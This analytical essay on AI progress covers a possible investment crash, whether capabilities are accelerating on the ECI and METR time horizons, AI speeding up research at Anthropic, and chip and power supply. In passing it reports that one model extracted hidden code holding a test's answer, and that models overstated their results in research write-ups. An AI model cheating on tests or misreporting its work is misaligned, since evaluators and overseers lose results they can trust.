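If the boom ended in a crash now, the buildings and power connections would last for decades, but the chips would not. However, total AI compute has been tripling every year, so about two thirds of it is less than a year old. If every company stopped buying chips tomorrow and each chip lasted four years, that two thirds would still be running after three years. The price of renting compute would fall, and university researchers and small companies could afford experiments that only the largest companies can run today.

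Research staff are more exposed, especially at companies that depend on new capital. The hyperscalers are better protected. Without new money from lenders or shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, the five together would have had to cut investment by less than 3%, provided they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. If their operating cash grows by another 23% in 2027, it would cover about four fifths of the $1.09 trillion of investment that Wachter and Wachter expect. But that cash would shrink if AI companies stopped renting computing power. Campbell Hutcheson, whose August study of Anthropic appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but that was before the sell-off.

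A crash would probably not end technical progress, but it would bring forward the slowdown that some forecasters already expect when compute stops growing so quickly. For a new AI winter to begin, share prices would have to fall and the profitable companies would also have to decide that AI research was not worth paying for.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that a crash is a normal stage in the middle of a technological revolution. She describes five revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century. In the first half, the installation period, investors chase quick gains and pay for far more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. A crash follows. If governments then adapt their laws and institutions, a deployment period begins, in which established companies spread the technology through the economy and many more people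 benefit. In her account, the railway crash of the 1840s came before the Victorian boom, and the crash of 1929 came before the growth after the Second World War.

If Perez's theory applies to AI, a crash would be compatible with decades of further adoption. But she wrote in 2024 that AI belongs to the information revolution that began in 1971, not to a new one. In that case, the crash her theory describes already happened in 2000, and the theory does not require another.

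Critics point out that five cases are very few, and that Perez fixed the start and end of each revolution after the fact. In 1984, Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak made a related objection to theories of long economic waves, arguing that nobody had shown why major innovations should arrive at regular intervals. The information revolution also fits Perez's theory poorly, since a second crash came in 2008 and no obvious golden age followed either crash. The theory is also little help in predicting dates, since by Perez's own count the turning point between installation and deployment took about two years in the 1840s and fourteen in the United States after 1929.

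## Are AI capabilities improving faster than before?

On most public measures, AI has improved about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. If progress is still accelerating, an intelligence explosion becomes more likely. If companies instead found one very productive method, progress may have sped up only once, and it could slow again when that method is exhausted. The public figures so far look more like a single speedup, but they mostly come from coding and mathematics and leave out the companies' unreleased models.

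### Epoch AI's study

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures. Two were the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon, the latter on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The other two were an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, it compared eight curves. The simplest was one straight line, which means a constant pace. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. A third, more flexible version was a line that could break at any point, or not at all, depending on what fit the data best. The other five curves bend upward, some only slightly. The most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches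 infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit known scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on scores they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added one model at a time and repeated the test until it reached the end of the data. It also tried several ways of choosing the models, such as using only record-setters or only the main numbered releases, and the result was broadly the same.

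The two lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI may also have missed a change in the WeirdML trend, because only about a year of the results comes from before reasoning models.

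The cause is less certain than the speedup, partly because companies made several changes within a few months. They began to use more reinforcement learning, have models write out their reasoning and use more compute on each answer. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that METR's time horizons began growing faster in October. Either these dates are imprecise or something else was already speeding up progress.

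### A step up or a steepening curve?

Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the earlier one, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The latest record in these data, 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was only half a point above the new trend line.

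An ever-steepening curve describes much of the same history. Epoch AI found that several such curves also predicted well. As an illustration, the quadratic curve that best fits the 18 record scores from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is roughly

ECI = 122.9 + 4.66t + 2.50t²,

where t is the number of years since GPT-4's release in March 2023. It misses none of the 18 scores by more than about 4 points, and many single scores are themselves uncertain by 2 or 3.

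| Date | Two straight lines | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 123 | 123 |
| September 2024 | 133, then 137 | 136 |
| January 2026 | 156 | 156 |
| June 2026 | 162 | 164 |
| End of 2026 | 170 | 177 |
| End of 2027 | 184 | 203 |
| End of 2028 | 198 | 234 |

The two look alike in the past because a curve that bends smoothly can pass close to a line that bends sharply. After that, the line keeps rising by 14 points a year, while the curve was already rising by 21 points a year in June 2026, and its rate increases by 5 points a year every year. By the end of 2028 they are 36 points apart, the same as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

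The summer of 2026 counts slightly against the curve. At the end of August the record was still 162.5, while the line predicted 165 and the curve 169. Twelve weeks without a new record is not unusual, since the December 2024 record lasted fifteen, and a gentler curve could still be right. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the further speedup METR found inside Anthropic shows clearly only when unreleased models are included, so these public scores can't confirm it or rule it out.

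### METR is running out of long tasks

METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months instead of every seven, but the newest estimates are too imprecise to show whether the pace has changed again. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the apparent acceleration of the previous months might be a statistical artifact. That acceleration rested heavily on the result for Claude Opus 4.6. The same result had already led Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, to call a January forecast for the year much too conservative.

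| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11 hours | 5–40 hours |

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the recent pace. From its 12 hours in February, doubling every four months would lead to about 27 hours by late June, and doubling every seven months would lead to about 19. GPT-5.6 Sol's range includes both of these figures and the original 12 hours.

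METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of METR's tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on a few results, and small choices in the analysis can change it noticeably. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

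How cheating is scored can affect the estimate far more. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11 hours in the table. Counting them as successes would give more than 270 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. Paying one person to attempt a task that takes a working month would cost about $25,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work in another study, and some people would fail. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, many with estimated completion times. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that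 need judgment.

### Work that a computer cannot check

Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed an acceleration, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up. Reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, so it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to appear.

METR's new tests support this worry. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society slowly, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

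These results show that models are weak at such work today, but not how fast they are improving at it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed widely. But most of those fields also had clear scoring, and METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

Data from real workplaces are more useful here. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, close to METR's recent pace, but it is much shorter than any in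 the table. This is partly because OpenAI's researchers, unlike METR's contractors, already know their projects.

The same calculation shows much less improvement at 80% success, where the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is very rough because it uses two success rates for each month, but it agrees with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. It also supports the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, because unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. AI may be improving quickly at work that someone can check and redo, but more slowly at work that has to be right the first time.

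Whether a computer can check the answer is only part of the explanation. Code is easier to test than most work, but writing the code that runs finished models for users was among the hardest tasks for OpenAI's agents. They succeeded at 25% of those tasks, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs.

### Equal steps that are not equally hard

Another objection is that neither scale has a natural unit. The ECI depends on an assumed mathematical link between ability and test scores, so its straight line since 2024 could hide an acceleration or a slowdown.

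For time horizons, the unevenness can be measured. Fithian found that the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is easy for models to cross. A speed-up within that stretch could be false, but Lee's figures show that models sped up after it. The horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, mostly within the easy stretch, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. It then grew 18-fold in 14 months, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Fithian's correction therefore makes the acceleration look larger.

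The tests also changed. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, areas where reasoning models do especially well. An index that includes more of these benchmarks may rise faster even if overall ability is not improving any faster. The ECI alone cannot rule this out, so evidence other than test scores is valuable.

Revenue is one such source. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic accounted for most of the increase, and Todd doubted that it could sustain its pace after catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is about the whole group's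 rate in 2025. Revenue also depends on prices and chip supply, but it shows little sign of a lasting second acceleration.

### Training for what is measured

AI companies have deliberately improved their models at coding and mathematics, so higher scores may partly reflect training for the tests. WeirdML, the benchmark that received the least attention, showed no speedup, which fits this suspicion. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased group of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks rarely punish mistakes or involve working with others.

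Poor timing data would distort the length of the horizons much more than their growth rate, unless the error grew with task length. Training for a test can also produce a real skill. The share of OpenAI researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed doubled from March to October, and those tasks came from the researchers' daily work, not a benchmark. Still, AI research is the work these companies most want to automate, so the figures are weak evidence of progress in law or management.

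### A gain that can happen only once

The most serious objection is that the speedup may be temporary. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute cannot keep multiplying. Companies also let models use much more compute per answer, which customers or investors have to pay for. If these two changes caused the acceleration, progress should slow as these increases level off.

The data up to the summer of 2026 fit both a lasting acceleration and a one-time shift toward reinforcement learning. The usual argument against a one-time shift is that it would produce a jump followed by the old pace, whereas the faster ECI trend continued for 21 months. But a company that raises the share of reinforcement learning a little with each model gets a series of small gains, which would look the same as a steeper trend.

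Even a single result is hard to explain. Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Todd considered whether Anthropic had been catching up, had increased training compute unusually fast, had taught the model general skills for long tasks, or had benefited from AI's help with research. Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was much larger. Claude Fable 5, two months later, was close to Epoch AI's existing trend.

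### What to look for in 2027

Epoch AI's trend predicts an ECI record of about 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a new record-setter. If progress had returned to 6 points a year after June 2026, the record would be about 166, while the quadratic curve predicts 177. Both are near the edges of the range, so only a surprising score in January would do much to show which prediction is right. By the end of 2027, the predictions are 172 for the slower pace, 184 for Epoch's trend and 203 for the quadratic curve, far enough apart that the error in a single score would hardly matter.

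A high ECI would be more convincing if it did not depend on spending more for each answer. METR has proposed a measure that accounts for spending, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, published in July, describes a first trial in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. People needed about $2,500 of labor for each further 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest estimated horizon was $3,300. Because the measure includes the cost of running the AI and its experiments, it would keep rising quickly only if AI achieved more per dollar.

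The 80% horizon on real work would show whether reliability is catching up. If that horizon began to double every few months at OpenAI, the main evidence for Naam's and Marcus's doubts would disappear. Faster progress on WeirdML, without special training for it, would suggest that the speedup was spreading beyond the skills that companies target, as would AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use.

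## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Public test scores leave out unreleased models, which are often the ones a company's own researchers use. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies heavily on this result.

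### What METR measured

METR's main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It covers three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes later models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

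The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

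METR's overall estimate of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on interviews and evidence that outsiders cannot see. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at other work.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez argues that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not sustained it this long. This argument is stronger against a breakthrough than against hiring, because new employees stay. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

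METR's best guess is that AI now contributes about 80% of a doubling. That is a factor of 1.7 if contributions multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74) and 1.8 if they add. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

AI mostly helped by assisting researchers. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. METR saw no shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

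### What the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything not already public, and it took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions. Outsiders therefore have the evidence to debate the benchmark trend but not the 80% figure. METR says the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

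METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the study. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies later if it criticizes redactions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

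Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a public version can leave out. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Not yet twice as fast" is technically true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed a number so close to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration.

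The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Her conclusion is less certain if Anthropic's pace in 2024 and 2025 was unusually slow, because the policy compares current progress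 with the fastest earlier pace.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published. He agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to hide the details of a training method, but a weaker one to hide totals such as an overall rate of algorithmic progress. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands on the threshold.

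### Why labor uplift is larger than acceleration

Labor uplift is the factor by which AI raises researchers' productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. Uplift is fourfold if a company would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them all and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

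Progress as a whole speeds up by less, because it also depends on compute. If labor and compute matter equally, one can write

speed of progress = labor^0.5 × compute^0.5.

With compute fixed, twice as much effective labor makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. An acceleration of 1.7 requires

1.7² ≈ 2.9 times the effective labor.

Anthropic's compute is growing, but it was also growing in the earlier period that METR used for comparison, so the formula is a reasonable guide to what AI adds. The equal weights are an assumption. The table shows the labor uplift that Anthropic would need under other weights, if AI caused 80% of METR's low, central or high estimate.

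| Acceleration due to AI | Labor has a weight of 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (low) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 (central) | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 2.4 (high) | 18.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

Someone who knew the true uplift could estimate the weights from it, and so judge how strongly a shortage of chips would hold back a company full of AI researchers, but uplift is hard to measure.

### Can researchers judge their own speed?

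In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Taken literally, a twelvefold gain means finishing eight hours of work in 40 minutes. With equal weights (0.5 for labor), it would speed up progress by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, which is more than METR's highest plausible figure for all causes together. Labor's weight would have to be 0.21 for the same gain to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.7.

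METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees voted with emoji and probably gave the question little thought. METR also had its own evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

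This trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that newer models probably speed programmers up, but that the method had become unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and they withheld from the study the tasks AI would have helped with most. The trial is still useful evidence about how accurate self-reports are. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing the difficulty of getting accurate answers. The survey also had a small sample and coarse questions.

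But the error in the trial is too small to account for the twelvefold figure. The programmers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long as without AI, when the tasks had actually taken 1.19 times as long, so they overrated AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 leaves 8, still far above 2.9. Either people overrate today's tools by much more, or Anthropic's employees were answering a different question. They may have been thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, many of which they would never have done by hand.

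Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that coding agents alone had probably still more than doubled researchers' productivity. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and other work has two thirds, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

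The calculation fails if researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half their time, they could now do at most twice as much of everything, and most of an eightfold increase in code would be useless. One reader told Kwa that easier coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Outside estimates were much lower in the spring of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had a fourfold uplift even with the new model. With equal weights, an uplift of 1.6 would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.26, so METR's central estimate implies a large increase within about six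 months.

### Tests of AI doing research alone

Researchers have also tested how well AI does research without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7, 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method. These models already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent something new.

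Epoch AI set a high standard by choosing a human method that had already succeeded. Most researchers who try to improve on the usual way of training a model also fail. The experiment would have been more informative if several human teams had started from the same point with the same budget. But human teams would probably not have overstated their results so badly, and overstating results is a serious weakness in an AI that nobody supervises.

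*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering but failed at the research, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly.

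*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), points the other way. It tests research taste separately from programming. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a person or a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend they matched the best human attempts around June 2026.

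If AI had the same advantage in a company's real research, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. With equal weights, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. But AI may well not have the same advantage there, because the recruited experts did not necessarily know their tasks as well as Anthropic's researchers know their own models, and experiments in such a test have to be small enough to repeat.

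The three results are compatible. In *TasteVal*, someone had already chosen a question worth asking and the model only had to answer it efficiently, while Epoch AI's models had to come up with an idea themselves. *TasteVal* also tested a newer model, so recent progress may explain some of the difference.

METR got similarly mixed results when it tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne, in *METR*. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test the same insights. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

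### How AI can help so much and still fail alone

Consider an invented project with ten steps, each of which takes a person a full working day. An AI does each step in minutes and gets it right 80% of the time. If it works alone and one wrong step ruins the project, its chance of success is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

If a researcher spends an hour checking each attempt and has the AI redo any wrong step, ten correct steps take 12.5 attempts on average. That takes 12.5 hours of the researcher's time instead of 80. The AI makes the researcher more than six times as productive, even though it fails about nine times out of ten by itself.

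The example also suggests that a small improvement in reliability could greatly increase what AI can do alone. If the AI got each step right 98% of the time, the researcher's time would fall only from 12.5 hours to 10.2, but the AI's chance of finishing the project alone would rise from 11% to 82%. A company might therefore see only modest changes in labor uplift shortly before it could hand whole projects to AI. This makes uplift figures a poor warning of full automation, and it makes tests of independent work valuable even while AI keeps failing them.

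Checking can take longer in real research than in the example. A researcher can often check a program in an hour, but may need months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. A person and an AI together gain much less when checking is slow.

### Evidence from other companies

At OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of compute to keep coding agents, which suggests a smaller effect than at Anthropic. In the equal-weights formula, a labor uplift of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, offsets that loss. With all its compute, the team would then progress about 1.2 times as fast as without agents. The speedup is 1.3 if labor's weight is 0.3 and 1.1 if it is 0.7, so it depends much less on the weights than the estimates for Anthropic do. The 30% figure is still a self-report, and researchers may hesitate to give up chips. But people who believed that AI made them 12 times as productive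 should have offered far more than 30%.

If METR or another outside group measured OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same way, the results would make it much clearer whether AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. The comparison would have to include unreleased models and cover the same months. It would also need separate figures for staff, training compute and experiment compute, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If the other companies use AI as heavily but have not sped up, it becomes more likely that Anthropic sped up because of hiring, or that its recent pace only looks fast compared with a slow start. If their progress sped up as their researchers began to use better models, the case for AI as the cause would be much stronger.

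Outsiders can get some evidence from open contests, whose results companies cannot redact. METR's *Notes* describe a study that separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But the contest uses so little compute that it cannot show how much a shortage of chips holds back a large company.

A company could get better evidence by giving a new internal model to a random half of its teams a month before the others, then comparing how much each half improved its algorithms with the same compute. That would measure the new model's effect without asking anyone how productive they felt. Giving some teams extra compute in the same month would also show how much labor and compute each contribute.

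## Can the supply of chips, power and data centers keep growing?

Most forecasters who expect AI progress to slow before about 2030 expect growth in computing power to slow first. By autumn 2026 that slowdown had not clearly begun. The world's supply of computing power was growing much more slowly than in 2023, but its growth rate had been roughly steady since 2024, and the leading AI companies' supply was growing faster than the world's.

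### Chips, calculations and dollars

Growth figures for compute are easy to confuse because some count chips and others measure computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped each quarter doubled because the newer chips were more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

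| What is growing | Unit | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter | computing power | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| All AI chips in the world | computing power | about 3-fold | 2025 |
| Largest single data center | computing power | 3.3-fold | August 2024 to June 2026 |
| Largest single data center | electrical power | 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | dollars | 4-fold | as of November 2026 |
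| OpenAI's compute spending | dollars | 3-fold | as of November 2026 |
| Largest training runs | total calculations | about 5-fold | since 2020 |

Chip sales are the most direct test of a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100, and about 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may have slowed a little further, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

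The world's total stock of chips lags behind sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, so a small drop in its growth would not mean that sales had weakened.

Money has become harder to turn into compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so quadrupling spending over a year would normally buy 5.2 times the compute. But AI chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and at those prices four times the money rents only 3.1 times as many of the same chips.

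### The largest data centers

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The estimate rests on ten record sizes, most of them inferred from satellite images, permits and company statements. When Epoch AI simulated errors in the sizes and dates, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

Electrical power at the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the hardware's energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity grows about 3.2-fold a year (2.3 × 1.4), so the two records are consistent.

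Epoch AI expected no data center much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. It then expected several new records, ending with Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend, but its trend line reaches about 5 million by then, which would put Hyperion some 30% below trend. The record would have grown only 2.2-fold a year since July 2026. This is a mild sign of slowing, though companies can also train one model across several linked sites, which they rarely do today.

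### How labs can outgrow the supply

A lab can increase its computing power faster than world supply grows for as long as it can take a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. The rest ran recommendation systems for videos and advertisements, smaller developers' models, and other workloads.

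OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. Its compute would grow faster, about 3.5-fold a year, because newer chips are more efficient.

Suppose that the leading labs have 25% of world compute and grow 3.5-fold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold. Their share then rises by a factor of 3.5/2.5 = 1.4 each year and reaches 100% after

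log(4) / log(1.4) ≈ 4.1 years,

or in early 2030, counting from the end of 2025. In practice they would have to slow down sooner, because other users would not give up all their chips. If the labs could get no more than 60%, they would reach the limit after 2.6 years, in mid-2028. From then on their compute could grow only as fast as world supply.

One lab can also grow by taking over another's compute. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which gave it more compute without adding to the world's stock of chips.

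### Power

Electricity already limits construction in some places. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 that companies plan far more data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can support. The agency expects that some will never be built, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

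Equipment is also slow to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's findings, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. A company that orders a turbine at the end of 2026 will get it around the end of 2031, so most of the turbines that will power data centers in 2030 must already be on order.

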